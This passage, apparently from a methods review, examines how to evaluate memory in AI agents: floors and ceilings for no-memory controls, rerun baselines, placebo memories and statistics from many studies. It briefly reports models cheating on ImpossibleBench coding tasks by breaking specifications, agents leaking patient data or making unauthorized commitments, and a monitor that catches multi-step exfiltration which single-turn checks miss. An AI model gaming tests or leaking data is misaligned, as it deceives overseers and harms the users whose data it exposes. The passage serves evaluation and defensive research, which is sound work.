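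On the invented streams, the violation rate for designs that search widely through old records typically rose with the length of the history and reached about 0.3 to 0.5. The rate for short-term memory, which holds only recent items, stayed flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2. Rates on Enron mail were lower, at 0.05 to 0.15. With 40 probes, a rate of 0.3 means 12 violations, and the Wilson interval for the rate on similar probes is 0.18 to 0.45. The upward trend is better supported than any single rate because the same probes were used at every length.

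The upward trend mostly remained when the researchers shuffled the stream before building the memory, first in blocks of 50 interactions and then completely. The memory's contents therefore mattered more than the order in which they arrived, although MemTree's rate dropped substantially after the complete shuffle.

Errors by the judge make the exact rates doubtful. A human annotator checked 161 replies that the judge's verdicts had labeled memory-induced and agreed with only 81. For the registrar, the annotator agreed with 29%. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise the rates equally at every history length and so can't create a trend. Their own audit gives some reason to doubt this, because the judge wrongly flagged 16.5% of safe replies with memory (112 of 678) and 4.5% of those without (35 of 772). In one case, it flagged a reply as mentioning a patient who appeared only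 in the retrieved records. A longer history may give the judge more such records, which could make its false alarms increase with length.

The study also tested agents with access to files. Each agent had written itself a note describing a workflow that exposes credentials, and the study surrounded the note with up to 20,000 tokens of routine material. Violations increased with the amount of material in all seven combinations of model and platform. The agent still had its note in the baseline with no added material, so comparing against this baseline isolates the effect of the surrounding material, not of memory as a whole.

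These experiments compare unguarded memory with no memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested their proposed monitor's predictions, but not the replies of an agent that used it. The monitor caught 97.0% of memory-induced violations in the medical stream and 98.4% in the registrar stream, but judging by its other scores, roughly half of its alarms were false. If the safeguard responds to an alarm by answering without memory, the matched NullMemory replies show what the agent would have written, so the researchers could estimate the guarded agent's violation rate from the replies they already have.

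### How much one pair of replies can show

The label "memory-induced" depends on two replies, and both are partly random. Suppose a probe leads to a violation with probability $p_M$ when the agent has memory and $p_0$ when it does not. The probability that a pair meets the first two conditions is

$$p_M(1-p_0) = (p_M - p_0) + p_0(1-p_M)$$

The term $p_M - p_0$ is the true effect of memory. The other term is the probability of the opposite result, an unsafe reply without memory and a safe one with it. The label does not count these pairs, so before the traceability condition is applied, it overstates the effect of memory by exactly that probability.

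The invented agent without memory breaks the rule one time in six on 18 of every 100 tasks. If both replies in every pair came from this agent, the first two conditions would flag 18 × 1/6 × 5/6 = 2.5 violations per 100 tasks as memory-induced, even though neither reply used memory. A rerun baseline measures this kind of error directly.

Traceability removes many of these chance cases and works best for leaks. If a reply to Patient B contains details from Patient A's file that appear only in the retrieved records, the agent is very unlikely to have produced them without memory, so $p_0$ is close to zero and one pair is enough.

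The no-memory control works less well for unauthorized commitments, which an agent can also make without memory. A student asked the registrar's assistant to confirm that a course requirement had been waived. With and without memory, the assistant confirmed the waiver and claimed to have updated the records, but the judge flagged only the reply with memory. The material retrieved from memory included an earlier approval, so the commitment seemed to come from it, even though the agent made the same commitment without it.

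Some links to memory are also guesses. In another example, the assistant told a student that she had 75 credits left to complete. The retrieved records didn't include that number, but they listed 45 credits for a different student, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that the assistant subtracted 45 from 120. Under their own rules, unclear cases should be treated as not memory-induced. The paper is also inconsistent about the matching reply, which the main text requires and an appendix describes as an optional check.

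In the audit, the annotator found 94 more unsafe replies with memory than without, a difference that can be counted without tracing any violation to its cause. Chance differences cancel on average in this figure, because it subtracts the pairs where only the no-memory reply was unsafe from the pairs where only the reply with memory was unsafe. The annotator also judged 81 violations to be memory-induced. The two figures are close, so in this sample the human-checked label gives about the right total, even if some individual labels are wrong.

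To show that memory caused a violation on a particular probe, researchers need several replies from each arm. They may already have the no-memory replies. NullMemory's chance of a violation on a probe, $p_0$, doesn't depend on the length of the history or the memory design, so replies generated across them are repeated draws from the same distribution. A stream of 4,000 interactions tested every 200 has 20 checkpoints, which with eight designs gives up to 160 no-memory replies per probe. If the researchers generated a new reply each time, they can estimate $p_0$ well without further runs. If they reused a single reply that happened to be safe, violations on that probe could look memory-induced in all 160 comparisons.

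## When the no-memory score is a floor and when it is not

Some tests are designed so that an agent with memory never scores below the same agent without it, which makes the no-memory score a lower bound. On other tests, agents can do worse with memory than without it, and the result may differ between models on the same tasks. Researchers often call the no-memory score a lower bound because they assume that memory can only add to what an agent can do.

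"Lower bound" is also ambiguous when the score is a violation rate, because it could mean the fewest violations or the worst performance. "Floor" and "ceiling" are clearer if they always refer to performance, so that a floor is the worst result an agent with memory can get and a ceiling is the best. A no-memory violation rate that no agent with memory can get below is a ceiling, even though it is the smallest number in the table.

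### Tests that require memory

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of a floor. The memory belongs to the safeguard rather than the agent. The safeguard is a monitor that inspects each plan of tool calls before the agent carries it out, and it can allow the plan, block it, ask the user to confirm it or send it back for revision. One version of the monitor judges each turn of a session separately. The other also tracks exposed sensitive items, accumulated permissions, repeated unsafe attempts and total cost.

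The researchers wrote 95 sessions that each contain an unsafe critical turn. The monitor caught none of these turns without session memory and all 95 with it. In one session, the agent reads a sensitive file, summarizes it and then sends the contents to an outside address. The last step is an ordinary network request, so a monitor that looks only at that turn allows it.

The zero shows that the test requires memory. It is weak evidence of how often a monitor without memory would miss real attacks, because the researchers wrote the sessions so that no single turn would reveal the attack. On a separate set of plans, the single-turn monitor had an F1 score of 0.50 on multi-step attacks. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms, and a score of 0.50 means the monitor caught at least a third of the attacks. The perfect score with session memory has a similar limitation, since the monitor's new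 checks closely match the four kinds of attack in the sessions. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested the monitor on recordings of agents in ordinary use.

The no-memory score is still a floor here. Zero is the lowest possible score, and session memory only gives the monitor extra reasons to ask for confirmation, so the monitor never lets through a turn it would have stopped without memory. For the same reason, session memory can't reduce false alarms and may add some. The monitor raised none in 25 harmless sessions, but that is too few to show that false alarms are rare.

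*DolphinBench* (2026) builds a floor into each of its tests of agent memory by requiring that an agent complete the task with the relevant history and fail without it. For example, a test might tell the agent to post an update in the team's channel without saying which messaging platform the team uses. But one failed attempt is weak evidence that a test needs memory. An agent that guesses correctly one time in five will fail a single check 80% of the time, and the test will then stay in the benchmark. Later no-memory runs would score above zero, so researchers still need to measure the floor.

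An agent may also fail without memory because the task is too hard for it. *Magnolia* (2026), which describes an agent for computational chemistry, tested this on four tasks by adding an oracle arm with the decisive facts in the prompt. In every task, the oracle arm passed the checks that separated the arms, so the agent with its memory off lacked knowledge, not reasoning ability. Each condition had only a handful of runs.

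### When a wrong note is worse than a guess

If an agent can succeed by guessing, a wrong memory can push its score below its no-memory score. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 300 scenarios. The model chooses among three actions, so a random guess is right a third of the time.

Half of the scenarios form the Benefit suite, where the model needs a stored fact, for example to book the user's "usual airline". Without memory, the four models scored between 0.35 and 0.37, which is close to chance. The other half form the Safety suite, where the prompt already contains current, authoritative information, such as a calendar entry that puts a meeting in Room B. Without memory, the models scored 0.98 or more.

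Hu and Ramachandran then gave the models outdated notes and measured two quantities:

$$\text{reliance} = P(\hat a = a_{\text{stale}}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{mem}} = \text{acc}(\text{condition}) - \text{acc}(\text{no memory})$$

Here $\hat a$ is the model's action, $a_{\text{stale}}$ is the action the outdated note suggests, and acc is the share of correct actions. Reliance measures how often the model follows the note, and $\Delta_{\text{mem}}$ measures the change in its accuracy compared with having no memory.

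In the Benefit suite, correct notes raised accuracy to between 0.94 and 1.00. With outdated notes, reliance was between 0.92 and 1.00, and $\Delta_{\text{mem}}$ was between −0.33 and −0.37. Accuracy thus fell almost to zero, far below chance, so the no-memory score, though low, was not a floor.

Memory can barely improve scores in the Safety suite, so the no-memory score is nearly a ceiling. The researchers made the outdated note more convincing in steps, for example by dating it later than the calendar entry. The table shows reliance on the note at each step.

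| Model | Plain outdated note | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 4 billion | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 8 billion | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The largest model ignored the plain note every time and followed the most misleading one every time. Its $\Delta_{\text{mem}}$ at level 3 was −1.00, meaning accuracy fell from perfect to zero. Someone who tested only the plain note would have concluded that memory was harmless for this model.

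The 8-billion-parameter model also followed every outdated note in the Benefit suite, but its $\Delta_{\text{mem}}$ there was only −0.37. A model can't lose more accuracy than it had without memory, so the same behavior looks much less harmful when the no-memory score is low. This means changes measured against no memory are not comparable between benchmarks with different no-memory scores.

The drop to zero is an extreme result from a test designed to mislead. The calendar entry was fixed text in the prompt, so the model couldn't check the calendar again, and the note had the later date, which people normally use to decide which information is current. In another test that put current and outdated information side by side, labeling each item with its source and time raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 0.41 to 0.95. The harm is also not specific to memory, since the three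 smaller models followed the same wrong text more often when it appeared as a document than as a memory.

In other experiments, larger models were not always safer with memory. Liang and colleagues found that stronger Sonnet and Opus models cheated more with memory on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by breaking the specification.

### Old notes about a changing map

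In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) measured a more direct kind of harm. Their agents have to cross an 8 × 8 grid of ice and deadly holes within 50 steps. An agent with memory starts with 64 notes, one for each square, recording whether the square is safe. Some squares then change, so a square marked safe may now be a hole. At every step, the agent also sees an accurate description of the entire grid, so correct notes add no information and outdated ones contradict what it sees.

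The experiment compared agents with no memory, unfiltered notes, and filtered notes. The filter has the model compare the notes with the current grid and removes those the model marks as outdated. Each of the 50 seeds fixed a map, and the agents played five episodes per seed, or 250 episodes in each arm. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the agent died, in the order no memory / unfiltered notes / filtered notes.

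| Model | Scattered changes | Clustered changes | Changes during the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.2 / 46.8 / 21.6 | 28.0 / 74.4 / 31.6 | 36.8 / 52.4 / 28.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.0 / 36.8 / 20.8 | 30.0 / 49.6 / 31.2 | 22.8 / 42.8 / 28.4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.0 / 2.0 / 0.0 | 8.0 / 12.0 / 10.0 | 4.0 / 14.0 / 6.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6 / 8.4 / 3.2 | 1.6 / 21.6 / 10.0 | 4.8 / 3.2 / 4.8 |

Sun and Zhang emphasize GPT-4o's results with clustered changes. Unfiltered notes raised its death rate from 28.0% with no memory to 74.4%, and the filter lowered it to 31.6%. The remaining 3.6-point difference could easily be due to chance. Even if all 250 episodes were independent, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about −4 to 12 points.

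With the other two kinds of change, GPT-4o died less often with filtered notes than with none, so its no-memory death rate was not a floor. Claude had its lowest death rate and its highest success rate without memory in all three settings. The notes contained no information that was missing from the grid, so statements such as "safe to walk" may have been easier for GPT-4o to use than the grid's letters, but the experiment did not test this.

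GPT-4o's death rate without memory was also low partly because the agent often neither died nor reached the goal. With clustered changes, this happened in 43.2% of episodes without memory, compared with 11.2% with unfiltered notes. Among episodes that ended in death or success, the share ending in death was 49% both without memory and with filtered notes. A longer step limit might therefore have raised the no-memory death rate.

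For some models, the 250 episodes per arm provide less evidence than 250 independent episodes would. All of Qwen's death and success rates are multiples of 2%, although 250 episodes would allow steps of 0.4%, so the five episodes on each map seem always to have ended the same way. If they did, the results are about as informative as 50 episodes. With clustered changes, Qwen would then have died on 4 maps without memory, 5 with filtered notes and 6 with unfiltered ones. GLM's results also need caution because its success rates with no memory and with filtered notes were identical in all three settings (88.4%, 83.2% and 93.2%), which would be a remarkable coincidence if the episodes were independent.

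Changing how the agent sees the grid can reverse the comparison between no memory and unfiltered notes. With a text description of the grid, GLM did slightly better without memory (88.4%) than with unfiltered notes (86.8%). In a smaller test with 30 episodes per arm, the agents saw a picture instead. GLM never reached the goal without memory there, so its no-memory score was a floor, but with unfiltered notes it succeeded in 23% of episodes with scattered changes. It was very bad at recognizing from the picture which notes were outdated, so partly wrong notes may have been the best information it could use.

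### Memory that gets worse with use

A no-memory score can look like a floor early in an experiment but not later. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repeatedly rewrite records of past tasks into general lessons, a process called consolidation. Their experiments measured task success, not violations. On WebShop, a simulated online store, an agent scored 0.20 without memory, 0.64 with lessons from 8 examples, and 0.20 again with lessons from 128. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, scores peaked after about 20 steps and sometimes fell below the no-memory level by step 100.

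Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 ten times on 33 visual puzzles to check that such declines were not due to chance. The table shows the mean and standard deviation across runs, and how many puzzles the model solved at least once.

| Memory | Puzzles solved per run | Solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% ± 5.4 | 33 of 33 |
| After one round of consolidation | 55.1% ± 4.9 | 22 of 33 |
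| After ten rounds | 38.5% ± 5.3 | 20 of 33 |

The loss of 20 points after ten rounds has a 95% interval of about 15 to 25 points, so chance can't explain it. The loss of 3.4 points after one round could be noise, but the results on individual puzzles changed a lot. With memory, the agent never solved 11 of the 33 puzzles and solved the other 22 in 83% of its attempts. Without memory, it had solved every puzzle at least once, but less reliably.

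The choice of puzzles favored the control, because the researchers used only puzzles that the model could solve without memory and left out any that an agent could solve only with memory. If they used the same ten runs to choose the puzzles, the result of 33 out of 33 was guaranteed. But the choice of puzzles can't explain why the score fell by 16.6 points between the first and tenth rounds, since the agent had memory in both.

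The damage came mainly from rewriting the lessons. In another experiment on the same kind of puzzle, an agent that rewrote its lessons after every example scored 43.2%, while one that kept the original records scored 76.6%. An agent that could add lessons but neither see nor change earlier ones scored 70.0%. The source material was the same each time, so whether the no-memory score is a floor can depend on how the agent maintains its notes.

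When a coding agent managed its own memory for 400 steps, its accuracy with each of four newer models rose above the no-memory level and later declined. At the end, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were 10 points below their no-memory scores, GLM 5.2 matched its own, and Claude Sonnet 5 was still 8 points above. These final comparisons are more informative than the decline from the peak, because picking the highest score selects for lucky results.

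For the invented office assistant, a comparison after 100 tasks may therefore not hold after 1,000. Suppose the assistant regularly condenses its notes and gradually drops the names of the patients they concern. The notes would become more likely to cause a leak, and the practice would have to test the arms again with a longer history.

### The recovered share

A single number can express how much of the harm from memory a safeguard removes. If $U$, $G$ and $N$ are the violation rates with unguarded memory, guarded memory and no memory, the recovered share is

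$$S = \frac{U-G}{U-N}$$

In the invented example, $S$ is (22 − 13)/(22 − 10), or 75%. A share of 0% means the safeguard made no difference, and 100% means it reduced violations to the no-memory level.

All three rates are noisy, and dividing by a difference can amplify the noise. Calculating the share separately from each column of the invented table gives values between 55% and 106%. If the runs in the three arms are independent, the standard error of the share is approximately

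$$\text{SE}(S) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\text{SE}_G^2 + (1-S)^2\,\text{SE}_U^2 + S^2\,\text{SE}_N^2}}{|U-N|}$$

With five runs per arm, this gives 12 percentage points. Fieller's method, which is more exact for ratios, gives a 95% interval from about 45% to just over 100%.

The denominator $U-N$ is the effect of unguarded memory. If memory had added only 2 violations per 100 tasks instead of 12, with the same share and the same standard errors for the three rates, the standard error of the share would be 69 points. If the 95% interval for $U-N$ includes zero, Fieller's method gives no finite range for the share, because dividing by a number close to zero can produce almost any value.

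Sun and Zhang's death rates illustrate what can go wrong. They lead to the following recovered shares.

| Model | Scattered changes | Clustered changes | Changes during the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 143% | 92% | 154% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76% | 58% | 100% |

GPT-4o's shares exceed 100% where it died less often with filtered notes than with no notes. The shares are also a misleading way to rank the filter's effects. The filter lowered GPT-4o's death rate by 42.8 points with clustered changes and by only 24.0 points with changes during the episode, but the smaller reduction has the larger share because memory had raised the death rate less there.

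Qwen's 50% comes from a reduction of 2 points out of 4, apparently one map out of two. One more fatal map with filtered notes would have made the share 0%, and one fewer would have made it 100%.

GLM's 100% result with changes during the episode is wrong as a measure of success. The filter raised deaths from 3.2% to 4.8%, which makes the numerator negative. The denominator is also negative, because unfiltered notes had led to fewer deaths than no memory, so the result is a positive percentage even though the filter increased deaths.

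The share also rises when the unguarded memory gets worse. If it led to 40 violations and the guarded count stayed at 13, the share would be 90%. Papers should therefore always print the three rates and their differences, with intervals. The share is worth adding only when unguarded memory clearly causes harm and the difference $U-N$ is several times its standard error.

### Choosing between floor, ceiling and reference

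A no-memory score is a floor when the design guarantees that memory can't make the result worse. Hossain and colleagues' monitor meets this condition because its session memory only adds checks. The Benefit suite shows that requiring a stored fact isn't enough to meet this condition, because an agent that guesses can do better than one that trusts a wrong note. A floor also applies to only one measure at a time. An agent that completes no tasks without memory can't complete fewer with it, but it can commit more violations.

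The no-memory score can be called a ceiling when it is already close to the best possible score, as in the Safety suite. Having all the necessary evidence in the current task does not justify the term, since GPT-4o could see the whole grid and still sometimes did better with filtered notes. If researchers select tasks because the agent solved them without memory, they should say that the selection created the ceiling.

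*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, includes an oracle arm in which the agent is given exactly the memories it needs. The agent still made mistakes, and its scores rose further when it was also told which tools to use and in what order. The paper therefore treats its oracle as an upper limit on what supplying the right memories can achieve for a given agent, not as a perfect solver.

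In most other cases, "reference" is the safest word for the no-memory control because it does not imply that the other arms will score above or below it. Sun and Zhang use the word for their own no-memory arm. *Memory as Belief* (2026) compared several memory methods on five benchmarks of difficult questions and coding problems, and some of the methods scored below the no-memory control.

A comparison also has to name its reference, because a different one can change the conclusion. In *Memory Tax*, He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026) tested 11 memory systems with three models on three benchmarks about past conversations. All 99 combinations scored higher than the same model without any context, but 90 scored lower than a simple system that searched the original conversations without building a memory. With GPT-5.6 Luna on LongMemEval, for example, the memory system MemOS scored 78.0%, which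 was 60.4 points above no context and 12.0 points below the simple search.

The invented office assistant's 10 violations without memory are a reference point, not a floor, because memory could prevent leaks as well as cause them. For instance, a note might record that a patient doesn't want her family to receive her emails. The 95% interval for guarded memory minus this reference extends slightly below zero, and treating the 10 violations as a floor would wrongly rule out those negative values.

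## Telling a memory effect from rerun noise and added text

A simple way to look for harm from memory is to run the agent once without it, then add memory, rerun the tasks the agent solved and count how many fail. Some will fail even if the memory has no effect.

Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. It solves about 70 in the first run. In a second run with nothing changed, it fails about 21 of those 70 and solves about 21 of the other 30, so its success rate is still about 70%. A researcher who had added a useless memory between the runs would conclude that it broke about 21 tasks if they looked only at the 70 first-run successes, or that it fixed about 21 if they looked only at the 30 failures.

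Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The solved tasks include some on which the agent was lucky, and its luck doesn't carry over to the next run. If $p_i$ is the chance of success on task $i$, the expected share of once-solved tasks that fail in a rerun is

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i p_i} = \frac{\mu_w}{\bar p}$$

where $\mu_w$ is the average within-task variance and $\bar p$ the mean success rate.

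Violations vary between runs in the same way. The invented office assistant without memory breaks the privacy rule on about 10 of its 100 tasks per run. In the next run, about 2.5 of those 10 tasks will have no violation, and about 2.5 of the other 90 will have one. A team that tested a useless filter only on the tasks that had violations in the first run would see violations fall by about a quarter.

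Selecting tasks more strictly helps only a little. If the tasks' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent fails 33% of the tasks on a rerun if it solved them in a single run, 30% if it solved them in at least two of three runs, and 20% if it solved them in all three. It still fails 8% of the tasks it solved in all of ten runs.

### Gain, Regression and the rerun baseline

Comparing averages over all tasks avoids the problem of selecting tasks by their results. But an average can't show whether memory breaks some tasks while fixing others. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee and colleagues measured both effects and how large each would be by chance.

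The memory system WikiTrace stores short lessons from earlier tasks. Each lesson links to a summary of its source episode and to the full record, so the agent can check a doubtful lesson before following it. In a second arm, called Insights Only, the agent gets the same lessons without the links. The two arms resemble guarded and unguarded memory, although the study measured task success, not violations. It used eight task suites, including household chores and science experiments in text simulations, Minecraft crafting, everyday tasks across apps, and customer service for an online shop. Each arm ran three times on each suite and rebuilt its memory for each run.

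For each task $i$, $B_i$ is 1 if the agent solved it in at least two of three runs without memory, and 0 otherwise. $M_{i,t}$ is the result with memory in run $t$. The two measures are

$$\text{Gain} = P(M_{i,t}=1 \mid B_i=0), \qquad \text{Regression} = P(M_{i,t}=0 \mid B_i=1)$$

Gain is how often the agent with memory solves tasks it usually failed without memory, and Regression is how often it fails tasks it usually solved without memory. Lee and colleagues then made three further runs without memory and scored them against the same $B_i$ as a rerun baseline. Because these runs and the memory runs both come after the selection, regression to the mean affects them equally and cancels out of the difference. It would not cancel out if the original three runs were reused as the comparison.

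| Arm | Regression | Gain above the rerun baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, rerun | 9.7% | – |
| Insights Only | 6.5% | 27 points |
| WikiTrace | 4.5% | 35 points |

With Insights Only, the agent failed 6.5% of the tasks it could already do, but the first row shows that it failed more of them when rerun with nothing changed. The 6.5% is therefore not evidence that Insights Only broke those tasks. WikiTrace was the only method whose 95% interval for Regression lay entirely below the range for the rerun baseline. Three older memory methods had Regression rates close to or above the baseline, and their Gain exceeded the baseline's by only 7 to 14 points.

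In some suites, the Gain figures are based on only a few tasks. Without memory, the agent usually failed only 6 of the 76 customer service tasks, so one task moves the rate by 17 points. One household suite seems to have had only three such tasks out of 101, yet it counts for an eighth of the average.

### How many failures memory explains

Lee and colleagues also examined 355 episodes, across all five memory methods, in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all three original runs without memory. A language-model judge compared each failed episode with a successful one and looked for where they diverged. It attributed the failure to a stored item only if the agent referred to the item in its reasoning or followed the item's steps.

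The judge found no link to memory in 171 of the 355 failures, or 48%. Of the rest, it attributed 70 to a wrong item, 41 to a sound item used outside its scope, 45 to a misused item, and 28 to the agent following one item when a better one was available. Wrong and out-of-scope items accounted for 13 failures with WikiTrace and 26 with Insights Only.

A failure linked to memory wasn't necessarily caused by it, because an agent can follow a lesson from memory and then fail for a reason that would have stopped it anyway. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's labels describe the agent's stated reasoning, not what produced the outcome. They could test the judge by giving it failed no-memory episodes together with a memory the agent never saw, and counting any item it links to the failure as a false alarm.

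Even if memory did cause every failure linked to it, it can still prevent more failures than it causes. That seems to have happened with WikiTrace, where the judge linked 28 failures to memory but total Regression was less than half the rerun baseline.

### Some memory arms vary much more

The arms also differed in how much their scores varied between runs. On crafting tasks with unfamiliar target items, the score was 56.3% ± 1.2 without memory (mean and standard deviation over three runs), 73.0% ± 10.7 with Insights Only and 81.3% ± 8.5 with WikiTrace. With a second model, an older method, ExpeL, scored 67.0% ± 14.1 on the same tasks, compared with 55.3% ± 2.1 without memory. These are the most extreme of many comparisons, but a large difference in spread is plausible because each memory run used a newly built memory.

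Averaged over the eight suites, the two memory arms, WikiTrace and Insights Only, scored 90.2% ± 1.6 and 87.0% ± 2.5. If the three runs of each arm are treated as independent, the 3.2-point difference has a 95% interval of about −2 to 8 points. The two arms share their lessons, so comparing them within each run could be much more precise, but the published means don't allow this. WikiTrace's advantage over no memory is much clearer, at 10.7 points with an interval of about 7 to 14.

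The published intervals for Gain and Regression show how the results might change with other tasks, but not with another memory build. Lee and colleagues calculated them by resampling tasks while keeping each task's runs together, so every resample used the same three builds.

### Lessons selected because they seemed to work

Selection can also exaggerate the benefits of memory. *VibeMemBench* (2026) tests whether lessons from past work on a code repository help an agent with a new task there. One model attempted each potential task four times without memory and four times with each of several candidate lessons or combinations of lessons. The benchmark includes only tasks where the best candidate led to more successes than no memory, 111 in total. In those selection runs, the success rate was 43.2% without memory and 78.6% with the chosen lessons.

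Luck alone can produce a gain of that size. Suppose a model solves a task half the time and the lesson is useless. Four attempts with the lesson will still beat four without it 36% of the time, by an average of 38 percentage points. Trying several candidates makes a lucky gain more likely. *VibeMemBench* acknowledges that noise inflates the selection result and reports that result separately.

The main experiment gave the chosen lessons to five other models, with four new runs per arm. Success rates rose for four models, by up to 4.5 points, and didn't change for the fifth. All five 95% intervals, calculated with a paired bootstrap over the 111 tasks, include zero. The interval for the largest gain, for Kimi K2.7 Code, is −0.2 to 9.5. Together, the results are more encouraging than any single interval suggests, but they aren't five independent confirmations because all five models attempted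 the same tasks. Changing models may also explain part of the drop from the 35-point gain in the selection runs. New runs of the original model would have shown how much of that gain was luck.

The benchmark also tested four existing memory systems, which had to find a useful record themselves, with three of the models. Eleven of the twelve pairings of model and system failed to beat the agent without memory, and the other gained 2.0 points, with an interval that includes zero. These eleven failures are weaker evidence against the systems than eleven independent results would be, because all four pairings for a model share one no-memory baseline. If that baseline happened to be high, all four systems would look bad together. Only one of the twelve intervals lies entirely below zero, and with twelve tests one such result could easily occur by chance.

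### Six sentences about dumplings and a cat

*VibeMemBench* also tested a placebo memory, replacing the lesson with six irrelevant sentences on topics such as a sleeping cat and a library's opening days. The three models given this placebo scored 0.7 to 3.4 points lower than they did with no memory. All three intervals include zero, so the placebo may have done slight harm or none, but there is no sign that extra text alone helps.

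The placebo also shows how much of the other results could be regression to the mean. The table adds up the changes in solved episodes across the three models, compared with their runs without memory. It separates tasks a model had solved in all four no-memory attempts from tasks it had failed at least once.

| Text added | Solved in all four attempts (140 cases) | Failed at least once (193 cases) |
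|---|---|---|
| Selected lesson | −51 | +82 |
| Irrelevant passage | −44 | +23 |
| Record from a memory system (average of four) | −64 | +33 |

If a model solved a task in all four attempts, its score cannot rise on a rerun, so some loss in the first column is inevitable. For example, an unchanged agent that solves a task 93% of the time will fail at least one of four new attempts in 25% of cases. With the selected lessons, the number of successes fell in 25.7% of the cases in the first column.

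*VibeMemBench* interprets such losses as harm to models that didn't need help and recommends supplying memories only when the agent is likely to fail without them. But the irrelevant passage about dumplings produced the same pattern, even though it couldn't have taught the agent anything about repairing software. Compared with that passage, the selected lessons led to only 7 fewer successes in the first column and 59 more in the second. This still suggests that lessons help most on tasks the agent finds hard, but most of the apparent harm on easy tasks disappears. The records from the memory systems did about as well overall as the irrelevant passage.

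The passage was not matched in length to the memories, so it doesn't show whether longer text would do harm. In a sample of failed comparisons, the memory systems supplied records that averaged 65 lines, and the longest had 414. *VibeMemBench* states this limitation and separately tested whether length matters. The test used 62 cases in which a model had done worse with a record containing stray instructions than without memory. Deleting the lines with instructions raised successes by 0.60 out of four attempts, and deleting the same number of other lines at random raised them by 0.48. The paper concludes that the amount of text caused the harm.

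But this experiment has the problem described at the start of the section. The 62 cases were chosen because the model had done badly on them, and the comparison reused those bad results instead of running the unedited records again. Some cases would have succeeded on a new run with nothing deleted, so how much either kind of deletion helped is unknown. The two kinds can fairly be compared with each other, since both used new runs, and they differed little.

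### A houseplant on the desk

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) used a placebo much closer in length to the real memories. Six models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, using the same ten search results for each question. The memory was usually one sentence, such as one saying that the user likes a certain publisher. The placebo was "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk." Each model answered each question ten times under each of ten conditions, for 3,000 episodes in total. Every episode with memory was paired with one without it that had the same model, question and order of search results.

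The houseplant memory made no detectable difference on average. It changed how often a given publisher appeared among the first three sources by between −2.7 and 2.3 percentage points, with intervals of roughly 5 points on either side. A memory naming a preferred publisher raised this rate by 33 to 39 points compared with no memory, and by 35 to 37 points compared with the houseplant memory, so the effect must come from what the memory said. A memory about distrusting mainstream media also raised the rate at which models cited articles containing misinformation, by 6.3 points compared with either control. That memory was two sentences long, so the houseplant memory matches its length less well.

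Two individual models seemed to react to the houseplant text. Claude Opus 5.5 shifted towards right-leaning publishers (p = 0.018), and Claude Fable 5.1 cited one right-leaning publisher 20 points more often (p = 0.022). But six models and five measures allow up to 30 comparisons, so chance alone would produce about one or two results like these. In a study of one model and one measure, either result could have been mistaken for a real effect of irrelevant text.

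One result depended on the choice of control. A memory that the user is a Democrat shifted citations left by 0.035 on Hagar's scale compared with no memory, and the interval included zero. Compared with the houseplant memory, the shift was 0.052 and the interval excluded zero, partly because the houseplant results happened to lean slightly the other way. Researchers who include both controls should therefore say beforehand which one the main test will use.

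### Blank and shuffled notes

Shuffled memory consists of real notes from a different task, so it looks like a working memory, unlike a sentence about a houseplant. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, compared shuffled memory with blank memory in agents that save notes to files during long tasks. These notes carry information within a task rather than between tasks, but the comparison works the same way. The first time an agent's earlier text was cleared from view, the researchers made three copies of the episode that differed only in their notes. One copy kept its notes, one had them erased, and one received notes of the same length from another task of the same type.

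Erasing the notes lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points, and swapping them for other notes of the same length and kind lowered it by 11.5, so the agent needed these particular notes. Copying the episode partway through gave all three arms the same start, which removes noise from before the notes changed.

However, an agent may act on shuffled notes, as the models in Hu and Ramachandran's experiments did with outdated notes, so a low score with shuffled memory can reflect bad advice as well as missing information. The problem is worse for a privacy safeguard, because giving the office assistant another patient's notes would supply private information that it could leak.

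### The smallest possible change

If results change when the memory changes, that is weaker evidence of a memory effect than it seems. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Success Rate* with simulated robots whose memory consists of numbers that the controlling model has learned to read. In one game, the robot has to pick the object that matches a color it saw earlier. The researchers repeated 388 episodes with different changes to the stored memory and counted how often success turned into failure or the reverse.

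| Change to the memory | Outcomes that changed |
|---|---|
| None (exact repeat) | 0% |
| Smallest numerical change | 11.9% |
| Different record, same color | 13.1% |
| Different record, different color | 14.2% |

The smallest change altered the stored numbers by one unit in the last place, the finest step the computer can represent. This can't have changed what the robot "remembered", yet it affected almost as many outcomes as replacing the color did. Replacing the color instead of keeping it added only 1.0 percentage point (90% interval −2.3 to 4.4). Researchers who tested only the conditions in the first and last rows would have concluded that the robot used the stored color.

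The experiment has two weaknesses. Installing a changed record involved a software step that was not part of the exact repeats, so that step may account for part of the 11.9%. The robot also succeeded about as often as it would have by guessing at random, at 34.0% with three colors and 23.5% with five, and it saw the color again in the tested episode. It may therefore have had little use for its memory.

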